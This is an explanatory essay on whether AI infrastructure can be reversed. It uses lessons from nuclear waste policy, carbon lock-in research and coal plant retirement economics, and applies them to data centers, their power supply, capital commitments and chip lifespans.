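# Keeping AI Infrastructure Reversible: Lessons from Carbon Lock-in and Coal Phase-outs

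## What it means for a technology to be reversible

In the study of technology, reversibility is the ability both to stop a technology from spreading further and to undo its unwanted results. It is mainly a concern for large technical systems, because money, laws, jobs and habits come to depend on them. Researchers have studied fossil-fuel power the most. They use the term "carbon lock-in" to describe how earlier choices of plants, pipelines and rules make it hard, and sometimes impossible, for a society to switch to lower-emission energy sources.

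The infrastructure of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of power plants, grid connections, data centers (buildings full of computers that store and process data), and the models and online services they run. Whether people could later turn back from it depends partly on AI itself, but is also part of a much older question about whether technologies can be reversed. Some of the most useful definitions of reversibility come from nuclear energy, where planners have to deal with waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years.

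### Stopping and undoing

In his doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (2017), Jan Peter Bergen set two conditions that a technology must meet to be fully reversible. It must be possible to stop its further development and deployment in a society, and to undo the undesirable outcomes of the development and deployment that have already happened.

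The conditions grew out of the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's proposal to treat nuclear energy as a social experiment. Laboratory tests cannot show everything about a reactor fleet, so people keep learning about the risks after the technology is in use, and they may learn that they should not continue. In *Reversible Experiments*, which is also a chapter of the dissertation, Bergen turned the first condition into a test for real cases by asking whether an authorized body would be reasonably able to switch to an alternative if problems arose. The test requires both a body with the power to act and an alternative to switch to. Switching may take effort, as long as the effort is reasonable.

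American nuclear power shows that a technology can meet one of the two conditions but not the other. Rising costs, stricter regulation and organized opposition had halted its expansion by the end of the 1970s, so stopping was possible, but the existing reactors kept running and producing waste. In France, the national utility, EDF, replaced the country's own gas-cooled reactor design with the pressurized water reactor while the nuclear program as a whole continued. Bergen calls this partial reversal. He treats reversibility as a matter of degree that also depends on what people in a given place are able to do. The same equipment can be reversible in one country and close to irreversible in another, so the statement "data centers are reversible" tells readers little unless it specifies where, by whom and to what degree.

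"Undoing" also needs unpacking, since nobody can go back in time. Bergen ranks four substitutes by how close they come:

1. Remediation removes the source of the problem and lets the surrounding system recover by itself.
2. Reconstruction removes the source and actively rebuilds the earlier state.
3. Containment leaves the source in place and shields people from it.
4. Compensation pays the people harmed when even containment is impossible.

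For a data center with its own gas turbines, remediation would mean removing the turbines and letting the air clear. Reconstruction would mean rehiring and retraining staff for work that an AI service had taken over, containment would mean building a wall against fan noise, and compensation would mean paying neighbors whose electricity bills had risen. Remediation and reconstruction are more valuable, but designers have to plan for them early. For example, an office will struggle to have staff do a job again if it has kept no record of how they used to do it.

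Bergen concludes that some reversibility is feasible and desirable, but that full reversibility is neither. One reason is that his two conditions can conflict. For example, a process called partitioning and transmutation might shorten the hazardous life of nuclear waste to 500–1,000 years, which would make the waste's effects easier to undo, but it needs such expensive and complex facilities that the process itself could become very hard to abandon. More generally, a technology has to settle into stable routines before it is of much use, and those routines make it hard to remove.

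### Reversing a decision and retrieving the waste

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) resulted from a four-year project involving 15 countries. It covers geological disposal, the burial of highly radioactive waste in deep rock. The agency defines "reversibility" as the ability in principle to change or go back on decisions made while a repository is being planned and built, and "retrievability" as the ability in principle to remove the waste once it is underground. It distinguishes having each ability from using it, so a country can build a repository that allows retrieval and never retrieve any waste.

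The distinction between reversing a decision and reversing its effects applies fairly directly to AI. A ministry that cancels its decision to process benefit claims with an AI service must still bring back experienced clerks, restore the old procedures and recover the case files in a usable format.

The agency recommends making decisions in steps, with "hold points" fixed in advance at which the responsible body decides whether to go back and records its decision. The parties should agree on the criteria beforehand, because an improvised reversal may look arbitrary and create mistrust. The aim is to keep the effort of reversal reasonable, though the agency says it need not be easy.

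The abilities to reverse decisions and to retrieve waste both shrink as work on a repository proceeds. Each decision builds on earlier ones, so reversing an early decision means reversing the later ones that depend on it. Retrieval gets harder as workers seal waste packages in place and backfill the tunnels. Bergen notes that final closure, possibly a century after the first waste goes in, ends any realistic prospect of either. He also takes up a point from Yannick Barthe, another scholar of nuclear waste, that reasons to retrieve the waste become more likely to arise over time, while the ability to do so declines. These reasons include better treatment methods, new uses for the material and the discovery that a repository performs worse than expected.

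The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency insists that a nuclear waste repository must be safe without counting on retrieval, so that nobody uses the promise of retrieval to justify an immature project. National rules require at most an argument that retrieval could take place. Removing a large part of the waste would generally require a new license, and funding would be arranged only after the decision to remove it. Some countries have run successful retrieval experiments, but the ability to reverse a technology is weak without a budget for doing so.

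### How choices harden

Economists and historians use the term path dependence for the process by which early choices reinforce themselves and narrow later ones. This often happens through increasing returns, in which something becomes more attractive to adopt as more people adopt it. Path dependence can lead to lock-in, a state in which past choices make switching away from a technology very costly or practically impossible.

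A sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered by stopping, such as the fee for digging a rail tunnel. Asset specificity is the degree to which an asset loses value when its owner puts it to another use, which is high for the tunnel and low for a delivery van.

Bergen's history of American nuclear waste disposal suggests that lock-in doesn't require much physical infrastructure. A National Research Council report proposed geological disposal in 1957, a federal law committed the country to it in 1982, and in 1987 Congress narrowed the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration gave up on that site in 2011. After more than fifty years, the United States had no working civilian repository, yet officials still preferred geological disposal. Research budgets, regulations and a shared belief in containment had sustained the commitment while alternatives went undeveloped.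 Bergen concedes that one cannot prove this was lock-in, since nobody knows whether officials would have rejected a better method had one existed. Still, the case is a reason not to measure commitment by how much has been built. A government could become dependent on AI through its laws and training programs well before most of the planned data centers are finished.

Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is easiest to change when its effects are least known. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*. A later legal treatment, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that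 early knowledge is limited because young technologies are still changing, and their effects show only as people deploy them, scale them up and build them into social and economic life. Those steps also make the technologies harder to control.

*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that the Collingridge dilemma is not a true dilemma. If it is read as a tendency instead, people can try to learn about a technology's effects sooner or keep the technology easy to change for longer. Collingridge himself favored keeping technologies flexible, and hold points, working alternatives and money set aside for removal are all ways to do that.

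### From coal plants to AI

In April 2022, Robbins and van Wynsberghe, two researchers at the University of Bonn, applied the idea of carbon lock-in to AI in *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. They observed that people usually discuss AI as a tool for improving infrastructure, such as traffic lights or fraud checks at banks, and argued that AI (by which they meant machine learning) is itself becoming infrastructure. They drew on four of the nine properties of infrastructure that Susan Leigh Star had listed: it sits inside other systems, users do not notice it while it works, they notice it when it breaks, and it grows in pieces on top of what is already there, as the early internet did on telephone lines. They also pointed to the 2021 Facebook outage, when many businesses in Ghana could not function.

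Robbins and van Wynsberghe compare AI to coal plants, which are expensive to build but cheap to operate. They describe how this creates political, economic and social conditions that make the plants difficult to replace. They expect AI to produce similar constraints, involving both its carbon emissions and its need for minerals, sensors, data networks, specialized chips and a way to dispose of them. They argue that people should ask before creating a model whether it is worth environmental harm "that we will be locked into for decades", and they think the answer will often be no.

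The paper's argument is conceptual. It does not measure how hard it is for any organization to leave an AI service, or show that a data center has the cost structure of a coal plant. Some of its evidence also weakens the claim that lock-in lasts for decades, at least for individual models. It notes that many AI systems failed during the COVID-19 pandemic because people's behavior had changed, so developers had to build new models. A model that needs replacing that often is not much like a power station. But demand for *some* model could last for decades, along with the wires, buildings and supply chains that serve it.

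In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an expert assessment published by the Gesellschaft für Informatik (the German computing society) in December 2025, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker treat lock-in as the stricter form of path dependence, one that rules out some future choices rather than just making them harder. They identify three kinds. Material lock-in comes from long-lived, expensive assets and supply chains. Cognitive and institutional lock-in occurs when one approach, at present very large models trained on specialized hardware, shapes industry standards, university courses and research priorities. Governance lock-in is their term for regulation that addresses only direct environmental effects and so gives nobody a reason to build a different kind of system.

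Their most useful addition on reversibility is infrastructure integration, a mechanism they distinguish from path dependence. When operators connect AI to power grids, water systems or hospitals, a local fault can spread into previously unconnected areas. Lock-in already makes it expensive to abandon a technology, and integration also makes it dangerous to do so suddenly. An off switch does not solve that problem if a water utility has no other way to run its pumps.

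Schön and colleagues acknowledge that they carried out a narrative literature review without a systematic protocol and interviewed six people, two for each of three case studies, whose comments they offer as illustration. Their assessment is more useful for identifying mechanisms to look for than for proving how strong any of them is. One of its four main policy proposals would require environmental and risk assessments before model releases and major building projects. The others concern independent verification, global governance and wider public participation, and none deals specifically with how to close what already exists.

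### Three layers

"AI infrastructure" covers things that age, move and fail in different ways, and it helps to take them in three layers.

The lowest is power and grid: generating plants, transmission lines and substations. This equipment is hard to move, but its asset specificity may be low, because a substation built for a data center can supply a factory if one wants to locate nearby. Such reuse helps the owner financially but does not always help reversibility in Bergen's sense, since a gas plant that loses its data center may sell its electricity to someone else and continue emitting. One oil and gas expert whom Schön and colleagues interviewed had already seen data centers seeking direct gas connections, and worried about the two industries becoming entangled.

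Buildings and chips sit above it. The chips are specialized, and much of their value depends on demand for AI computing. If one AI company fails, a rival can take over its machines, so chips are a fairly safe asset against that kind of reversal. They are a poor one against a fall in demand for AI as a whole, which would hit every owner at once.

The top layer is models and the services that use them. It looks the most reversible of the three because an operator can withdraw a model in minutes. The first condition may hold for a service that one company controls, but it fails for a model released for anyone to download, since nobody can recall the copies. The second condition depends on what users have given up while using the model. Even replacing one model with another can take work. An expert on waste-sorting robots told Schön and colleagues that a model trained at one facility did not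 succeed at another nearby.

### Pausing, turning down, switching and retiring

Public argument about "stopping" AI tends to run together four actions that have different effects on these layers.

Pausing growth means adding nothing new. A county that stops approving data centers has paused growth within its borders, but existing sites run as before. This is roughly what happened to American nuclear power. A pause is relevant only to Bergen's first condition.

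Turning down means temporarily running existing equipment at a lower level. A data center might cut its electricity use for a few hours on a hot afternoon when the grid is short of power (called curtailment in the electricity industry), or a company might limit how many requests its service accepts. The equipment stays in place and can return to full output the same evening. A site that can do this is easier for a grid to supply, but this ability is weak evidence that its customers could manage without the site permanently.

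Switching supplier means moving from one company's model or data center to another's. It protects customers if their supplier raises prices, has outages or goes bankrupt, but it doesn't reduce their dependence on AI. EDF's change of reactor design was a similarly limited reversal, since France continued to rely on nuclear power.

Retiring means closing equipment or ending a service permanently. It is the only one of the four that meets Bergen's second condition, though just partly, because someone still has to clear the site, deal with the discarded hardware and find another way to do the work. It also requires the greatest sacrifice from the owner, who has already paid for the equipment and would lose whatever it still earns above its running cost.

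## Why equipment already paid for keeps running

An owner deciding whether to retire a working power plant compares the plant's future income with the cost of running it. The money spent on construction is a sunk cost and doesn't affect the decision, so the owner does better by keeping the plant open as long as its income exceeds its running cost.

Suppose a coal plant has a running cost of $30 per megawatt-hour (MWh), which is about a month's electricity for a typical American home. Including construction, the cost is $55. If the market price of electricity falls to $45, the owner will never recover the full investment. But each MWh still sells for $15 more than the running cost, so the plant keeps running. Closing it makes sense only if the price falls below $30.

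A company thinking of building a wind farm has not spent its money yet, so it needs a price that covers its levelized cost, which is the full cost of building and running new equipment, spread over the units it produces. If that cost is $60 per unit, the wind farm cannot drive out the coal plant, because it would have to sell below $30 to do so. As Rhoden (2026) points out in *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants*, levelized cost is used to decide whether to build a new plant. For an existing plant, the relevant costs are those that closing it would avoid, such as fuel, carbon charges and fixed operating costs.

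The test favors existing equipment, clean or dirty. Once built, the wind farm costs very little to run, so displacing it with something new would be even harder than displacing the coal plant.

### The carbon price that closes a plant

A government can change the comparison by charging for each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) that a plant emits. The charge needed to make replacement worthwhile is:

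**carbon price = (levelized cost of the clean replacement − running cost of the old plant) ÷ tonnes of CO2 the old plant emits per MWh**

If the coal plant emits one tonne per MWh, the break-even carbon price is (60 − 30) ÷ 1, or $30 a tonne. That charge raises the plant's running cost from $30 to $60 per MWh, equal to the full cost of the wind farm.

Before anyone had built either plant, an investor would have compared $60 for wind with $55 for coal, and a carbon price of just over $5 would have made wind cheaper. Once the coal plant is built, the carbon price has to be just over $30, because the owner no longer counts the $25 cost of building it.

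The formula assumes that the replacement emits nothing and that its electricity is equally useful. Wind and solar farms do not produce on demand, so a fair comparison may need to add the cost of storage or backup to their levelized cost.

When clean power becomes cheap enough, the formula gives a negative number, so replacement would save money even without a carbon price. Carbon Brief's *Mapped* (2018), updated with data through 2019, reported that building new wind and solar would already be cheaper than continuing to run half of the world's existing coal plants. Yet global coal capacity grew by 3.5% in 2025, according to Global Energy Monitor's *The world is using less coal, even as it builds more* (2026). The cost test alone is therefore a poor predictor of closures. Piggot and Erickson (2020), in *Breaking the habit of fossil-fueled development*, attribute part of the gap to politics,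 since some regulators keep favoring coal even when closing plants would clearly be cheaper.

### Four measures of lock-in

Erickson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing carbon lock-in*, built the unlocking formula into a wider method for comparing technologies. They used two scenarios from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental energy body. One was a high-carbon path that they treated as business as usual, and the other was a path designed to keep global warming to 2°C. For each technology they estimated four things:

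- **Equipment lifetime.** This is the average number of years the equipment normally operates, taken mainly from IEA data. A long life means fewer natural occasions to replace it.
- **Over-committed emissions.** They added up the lifetime emissions of equipment that would be installed between 2015 and 2030 on the high-carbon path but not on the 2°C path, plus the extra emissions from choosing less efficient models. If a country builds two coal plants a year when the 2°C path allows one, it over-commits one plant's lifetime emissions each year.
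- **Cost of unlocking.** This is the carbon price given by the formula above. They assumed that replacement happens halfway through the old equipment's life, so for a 40-year coal plant built in 2015 they used the expected cost of wind power in 2035.
- **Techno-institutional strength.** Gregory Unruh's term "techno-institutional complex" refers to a technology together with the firms, laws and habits that grew up around it and sustain it. As a rough indicator of its strength, Erickson and colleagues divided a technology's 2030 market share on the high-carbon path by its share on the 2°C path. Coal power had 44% on one and 23% on the other, for a ratio of 1.9.

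Coal power was one of the greatest risks in the assessment. Its plants last 45 years on average, and it accounted for 200 billion of the 270 billion tonnes of over-committed CO2. The average carbon price needed to unlock it was only about $30 a tonne, but that was higher than the price in most countries at the time. Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Lock-In*, a review of the field, cite the same study for a price of up to $100, so the price needed evidently varied widely. Unlocking gas plants required about $20 a tonne, and they accounted for 25 billion tonnes of over-committed CO2.

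Gasoline and diesel cars over-committed only 14 billion tonnes, and they wear out much sooner than power plants, but retiring them early would take a carbon price of more than $1,000 a tonne. Suppose replacing a working car costs its owner an extra $2,500 a year, after fuel savings, and avoids two tonnes of CO2 a year. The formula then gives a price of $1,250 a tonne, because a lot of capital is tied up in a machine that emits fairly little. It would be much cheaper to buy an efficient car in the first place. Equipment with a short life can therefore still be expensive to retire early, but because it soon needs replacing, a government that waits will soon get another chance to influence the purchase.

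Erickson and colleagues say their results depend heavily on which two scenarios they compare. The IEA described its high-carbon scenario as "where the world is now heading", but if the world was heading for less coal than that scenario assumed, the over-committed total was too high. Erickson and colleagues also regard gas as one of the largest uncertainties, because its price fluctuates and experts disagree about its place in a low-carbon future.

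Another problem is that two of the four measures, over-committed emissions and techno-institutional strength, come from the gap between the same two scenarios, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. A technology that the IEA expected to grow quickly will tend to score high on both. Market share is also a crude substitute for political influence. Erickson and colleagues suggest that local studies could instead use research spending, campaign contributions, jobs and consumer habits.

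The discount rate also matters. The study used 10% a year, which makes wind and solar look expensive because most of their costs come at the start. A lower rate would reduce the carbon price needed to displace existing coal plants. The method is probably best for ranking technologies and finding where more detailed work is needed. It is much less reliable for estimating specific dollar figures.

### Emissions committed in advance

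The idea of over-committed emissions builds on *Commitment accounting of CO2 emissions* (Davis and Socolow, 2014), which proposed recording all of a power plant's expected lifetime emissions in the year it opens. If a plant will run for five years and emit one unit a year, ordinary accounts record one unit each year, while commitment accounting records all five in the first. These "committed emissions" show the consequences of a construction boom much sooner than annual emissions do. Davis and Socolow estimate that every 6 gigawatts (GW) of new coal capacity, or every 12 GW of new gas capacity, commits the world to about a billion tonnes of CO2.

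Davis and Socolow stress that committed emissions are not inevitable. If the owner closes the five-year plant after four years, the fifth unit disappears from the account. The total therefore depends heavily on how long plants run. For the fossil-fuel power plants that existed in 2012, the remaining commitment was 98 billion tonnes if each plant lasted 20 years, 307 billion at 40 years and 578 billion at 60.

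Davis and Socolow based their central assumption of a 40-year lifetime on the records of 5,841 retired generators. The median retirement ages were 37 years for gas, 35 for oil and 32 for coal. This sample could easily mislead because it leaves out all the generators still running, including the longest-lived ones. More fundamentally, Davis and Socolow note that equipment failure seldom prompts a retirement. Owners usually decide based on operating costs, replacement costs and revenue. A plant's lifetime is therefore largely a result of the running-cost test, and assuming 40 years means assuming the outcome of that test. If clean power gets cheaper, the same plant will close sooner. *Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression* tries to improve on the flat 40 years by predicting a retirement age for each coal unit, although any such forecast still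 has to be based on past closures.

*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the standard global estimate, covers the power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings that existed in 2018. If people kept using this equipment as they had in the past, it would emit 658 billion tonnes, including 358 billion from electricity. Proposed power plants would add 188 billion. The estimate for existing equipment ranges from 226 billion to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long it lasts and how heavily people use it. Changing its lifetime by five years moves the total by 70–100 billion tonnes.

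That estimate is still in use. Rhoden's October 2026 paper puts it at over 650 billion tonnes, though it attributes the emissions to power plants alone, while Tong and colleagues also counted the rest of the energy system. For comparison, the Global Carbon Project, which tracks emissions each year, put the remaining budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C at 170 billion tonnes in 2025. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025) gives 1,055 billion for an even chance of staying within 2°C. The 2018 commitment shouldn't simply be subtracted from these budgets, because some of it has already been emitted and more equipment has been built. But it exceeds the 1.5°C budget by so much that more careful accounting is unlikely to close the gap.

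Another weakness of committed-emissions estimates is that they have to assume how much plants will run. Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10 year global high in 2025* reports that 97 GW of coal plants opened that year, which commits the world to about 16 billion tonnes of CO2 under Davis and Socolow's rule of thumb. However, the rule assumes that coal plants produce 44% of their maximum output, and owners can keep plants open but use them less. Global Energy Monitor found that coal generation fell by 0.6% in 2025 even as capacity grew. In the estimates by Tong and colleagues, changing how much plants run by nine percentage points has about the same effect as changing their lifetime by five years.

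Similar doubts apply to the gas plants that companies want to build for data centers. In January 2026, *Betting big on data centers* (Martos, 2026) counted 252 GW of US gas capacity in development, including projects that companies had only announced. *US leads record global surge in gas-fired power driven by AI demands*, a news story republished by e-mc2.gr, put these projects' lifetime emissions at 12.1 billion tonnes. Davis and Socolow's rule would give about 21 billion tonnes for the same capacity, largely because it is based on older plants that emit more per MWh.

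By August the count had reached 378 GW, half of it meant to power data centers directly, according to Martos (2026). Only 16.9 GW of that half was under construction. Martos, who manages the gas plant tracker at Global Energy Monitor, says it is nearly impossible to tell fanciful proposals from those with a real chance of going ahead. An estimate of AI's committed emissions could therefore be wrong by a factor of several, even before accounting for how long the plants will last. Plants under construction are a much firmer basis for such an estimate than announced ones.

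### What the owner loses

A stranded asset is one that its owner retires before it has repaid its cost or earned its expected profit. Seto and colleagues separate these two losses with a curve showing a plant's value to its owner over time. The curve starts at zero and drops as the owner pays for construction. It then climbs as the plant earns income, crosses zero when the plant has repaid its cost, and keeps rising while the plant makes a profit. Late in the plant's life, maintenance costs reduce the returns and the curve turns down again.

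If the plant closes while the curve is still below zero, the owner has both *stranded investment*, the capital costs the plant has not yet repaid, and *stranded profit*, the gains expected after payback. If it closes after the curve crosses zero, the owner has only stranded profit.

A plant that costs $1 billion to build and earns $50 million a year above its running cost for 40 years would pay for itself after 20 years, ignoring interest. Closing it after year 12 would lose the owner $400 million of investment and $1 billion of profit. By year 25 the owner would have recovered the investment, so closing it then would lose only the remaining $750 million of profit.

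In both cases the owner's total loss is the income the plant would have earned above its running cost in its remaining years. An owner will resist losing $750 million whether accountants call it investment or profit, so even a plant that has fully paid for itself can be hard to close. The distinction matters more in arguments about fairness, because a government may feel obliged to help investors recover money they spent in good faith under the old rules but see less reason to guarantee them 15 more years of profit. Lenders care mainly about whether the plant closes before its debts are repaid.

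Tong and colleagues show that such losses would be smallest, per tonne of CO2 avoided, for power and industrial equipment. This equipment accounts for more than three-quarters of committed emissions but only about $5 trillion of the estimated $22 trillion value of all CO2-emitting energy equipment. Transportation equipment makes up roughly two-thirds of the value and under 10% of the emissions. This fits the high carbon price that Erickson and colleagues found for cars, and it suggests starting early retirement with power plants and factories where affordable alternatives exist.

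### Why owners wait

Unlike the owner described so far, real owners don't know next year's carbon price, and they can't bring back a dismantled plant if that price drops. Keeping the plant open therefore has an option value, which is the extra value of being able to change course after learning more. An owner can rationally run a plant at a loss for a while in case conditions improve.

Rhoden measured this effect in a model of 850 European fossil-fuel plants with a combined capacity of 230 GW. Every five years from 2025 to 2045, each owner decides whether to keep the plant running or close it permanently, based on the carbon price and the plant's age. The carbon price moves randomly between low, middle and high levels. Rhoden isolated the effect of uncertainty by widening the gap between these levels while keeping the expected price the same. The model assumes that electricity sells for €80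 per MWh.

| Fuel | Fuel cost (€/MWh) | CO2 (tonnes/MWh) | Carbon price that closes the plant, future price known (€/tonne) | Same, future price uncertain (€/tonne) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural gas | 55 | 0.358 | 40.5 | 44.9 |
| Hard coal | 11.6 | 0.867 | 41.9 | 46.9 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 2.3 | 1.049 | 61.5 | 68.2 |

Uncertainty about future carbon prices raised the carbon price at which owners would close their plants by about 11%. At €45, for example, the owner of a typical hard coal plant would close it if sure the price would last, but would keep it open if the price might fall. A stable carbon price could therefore close the same plants as an unpredictable one about a tenth higher.

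Gas plants close first even though they emit the least. In a rough calculation from Rhoden's inputs, a gas plant has €14 left from each MWh after €55 for fuel and about €11 for fixed costs. It emits 0.358 tonnes per MWh, so a carbon price of about €39 a tonne wipes out that margin. Lignite is so cheap that its plants have about €66 left per MWh, so closing them takes about €63 a tonne even though they emit three times as much. These figures are close to the model's results under certainty, which also account for aging and closure costs. A carbon price therefore doesn't reliably remove the most polluting equipment first.

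The exact thresholds are uncertain. At Europe's average 2025 carbon price of about €80 a tonne, the model closes all 850 plants in its first five-year period. Since they were still operating that year, the model probably leaves out something important. Rhoden lists several omissions, including payments for keeping capacity available and the rise in electricity prices as plants close. The model also doesn't let owners shut plants down temporarily. An earlier study of a coal plant found that this option raised the carbon price at which the plant would close permanently from €45.6 to €162 a tonne.

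Rhoden's results are most sensitive to the price of electricity. Varying it from €50 to €110 per MWh changed the closing price for hard coal nearly tenfold. If demand from data centers pushes up electricity prices, it raises the income of old fossil-fuel plants elsewhere on the grid, and those plants will stay open longer. Counting only the data centers' own gas plants would miss this effect.

### What could take the place of a tonne

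The running-cost test applies almost unchanged to a data center. Its owner will keep it open as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity, staff and repairs, even if that revenue never covers the cost of the building and chips. But chips need replacing sooner than boilers, so the owner must decide more often whether to invest again.

The numerator of the unlocking formula also applies to AI. For example, an AI service might process a benefits office's claims at a running cost of $2 each, while going back to clerks would cost $12 each, including hiring and training. Switching back would make financial sense only with a subsidy to the office, or a charge on the AI service, of $10 a claim.

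The first problem is the denominator, which in the coal formula is tonnes of CO2. A tonne of CO2 has much the same effect on the climate wherever someone emits it, and analysts can estimate emissions from the fuel burned. They can also add up the tonnes and compare the total with a carbon budget. The possible harms of AI include wrongly denied claims, lost skills, higher electricity bills and dependence on a single supplier, and there is no accepted way to convert one into another.

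Even AI's carbon emissions alone are hard to measure. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization (2026)* reports that published records rarely show whether a data center mainly serves AI or other work, such as streaming and web hosting. *The environmental impact of ICT (2026)* finds that estimates of AI's share of data-center electricity vary widely, partly because researchers define AI differently.

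A comparable measure would also need a baseline. Erickson and colleagues could call some coal plants excessive because governments had adopted a temperature goal and the IEA had worked out a path to meet it. People have not reached a similar agreement on how much AI is too much. Those who expect it to cure diseases and those who expect mass unemployment would choose different baselines, and their estimates of "over-commitment" would mostly reflect that disagreement. The carbon field has not settled its standards either. The Canadian Climate Institute, in *Locking out carbon lock-in (Part I)*, says that financial firms still lack common terms and thresholds for judging whether a project fits a net-zero future.

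Much of the value of being able to reverse AI deployment comes from protecting against problems that nobody has identified yet, and a measure based on known harms would leave those out. It may be more useful to report the cost of switching per unit of work, the time it would take and the amount of work affected than to wait for a perfect unit of harm. The benefits office could report that going back to clerks would cost $10 more per claim, take eight months and affect 200,000 claims a year. Those figures would help a minister judge how hard turning back would be, even if people still disagreed about whether the AI service was doing any harm.

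## How long each part of the AI build-out ties up money

A coal plant is mostly a single investment that lasts about 45 years, while an AI data center combines several investments with very different lifespans. Its owner may replace the chips after five years, but the substation that powers them can work for 40. The cost of abandoning a data center therefore depends on which parts the owner has bought recently.

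### What the money buys

A large AI site typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits. A one-gigawatt site uses about as much electricity as a million American homes. Of the $44 billion, $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to cooling, electrical equipment, the building, labor and land.

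Other estimates differ. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), a news report on an analysis by the brokerage Bernstein, gives $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia has said $50–60 billion. Bernstein attributes 58% of the cost of each rack of servers to computing hardware ($3.4 million of $5.9 million). Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites a McKinsey projection of 60% for hardware, 25% for power and cooling, and 15% for construction. Epoch AI's figures imply 68% for hardware.

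The table combines these estimates, so its shares do not add up to exactly 100%.

| Part | Share of campus cost | Expected life | Resale or reuse | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 58–68% | 5–6 years in company accounts; 1–3 in the lowest estimates | Other AI companies can use them, but the used market is thin | A cloud company, or a firm that rents out computing |
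| Cooling and electrical equipment | 25–33% | Roughly 12–15 years | Can serve later chips, if they suit it | The site's owner |
| Building | About 15% | 20 years or more | Can house later chips | A cloud company or a landlord |
| Substations and lines | Perhaps 5% | About 40 years | Can supply other large electricity users | Often the local utility |
| Gas and nuclear plants | Usually outside the campus budget | About 37 years for gas; 40 or more for nuclear | Can sell power to the grid | A utility, power company or site developer |

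The figures for long-lived parts are the least certain. The 12–15 years for cooling and electrical equipment comes from a separate Epoch AI cost model, which puts a facility's yearly cost at 13% of its price, including a return on the money invested. At a discount rate of 8–10%, that implies a life of 12–15 years for the whole facility. The shell probably lasts longer, since some companies have signed 30-year leases. The 37 years for gas plants is the median age in the retirement records that Davis and Socolow used. An American reactor's first operating license lasts 40 years, and its owner can apply for 20-year extensions.

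The parts of one site can also have different owners. Kshirsagar describes how CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, bought at least 250,000 Nvidia chips and signed $22.4 billion in contracts to supply OpenAI. If OpenAI left, CoreWeave would still own the chips and would look for another customer. A tenant can therefore leave without anyone retiring the infrastructure.

### More than $3 trillion in commitments

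Five companies expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital expenditures in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. In the third quarter, all except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Some are borrowing to cover the difference, so lenders could also lose money if the sites close early.

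Companies have promised much more for later years. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet had over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta had over $800 billion. A similar count in July reached $2.4 trillion but left out Oracle, which accounts for part of the difference.

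The $3 trillion is a poor measure of how much AI infrastructure companies will build. About $1.3 trillion of it is payments on future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is other orders, many of them for delivery much sooner. A $30 billion lease paid evenly over 30 years costs $1 billion a year, while a $30 billion chip order might fall due within months, but both add $30 billion to the total. The companies also report their commitments differently, and the total includes some spending unrelated to data centers, such as Meta's on consumer devices and Alphabet's and Amazon's on content licenses.

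IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on the same figures, notes that they exclude existing leases and debt, and that Microsoft's purchase and construction orders date from June. Adding the $828 billion to the $3 trillion would count some money twice, because some of this year's spending pays for orders that companies had already counted as commitments.

The mix of contracts matters more for reversibility than the total. Slightly less than half of Meta's commitments are for data center leases that have not started yet. Unlike the price of a finished building, that money is not yet sunk, but Meta has signed the leases, and whether it could get out of them depends on their exit terms.

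### How long a chip stays useful

Companies spread the expense of a chip over its expected useful life, rather than recording it all at purchase, a practice called depreciation. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip. The annual expense is $10,000 if the company assumes a four-year life and $5,000 if it assumes eight years, so the longer assumption raises reported profit although nothing real has changed.

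Cloud companies commonly depreciated their servers over three or four years, but have since moved to five or six, according to Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026). Alphabet and Microsoft use six years, according to 李's June 2026 Chinese article, *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*. In early 2025, Amazon went back from six years to five for some equipment because AI technology was changing faster. At about the same time, Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which cut its depreciation by $2.29 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Hudson Labs.

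Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks these lives are too long. He estimates that the largest companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Kshirsagar argues that AI chips last only one to three years. He cites an unnamed Google architect who said that heat and electrical stress wear out chips running at 60–70% of capacity in one to two years, or three at most. He also argues that chips become obsolete before they break. Nvidia's GB200 chip runs trained AI models four to five times faster than its H100, so companies using older chips may struggle to compete.

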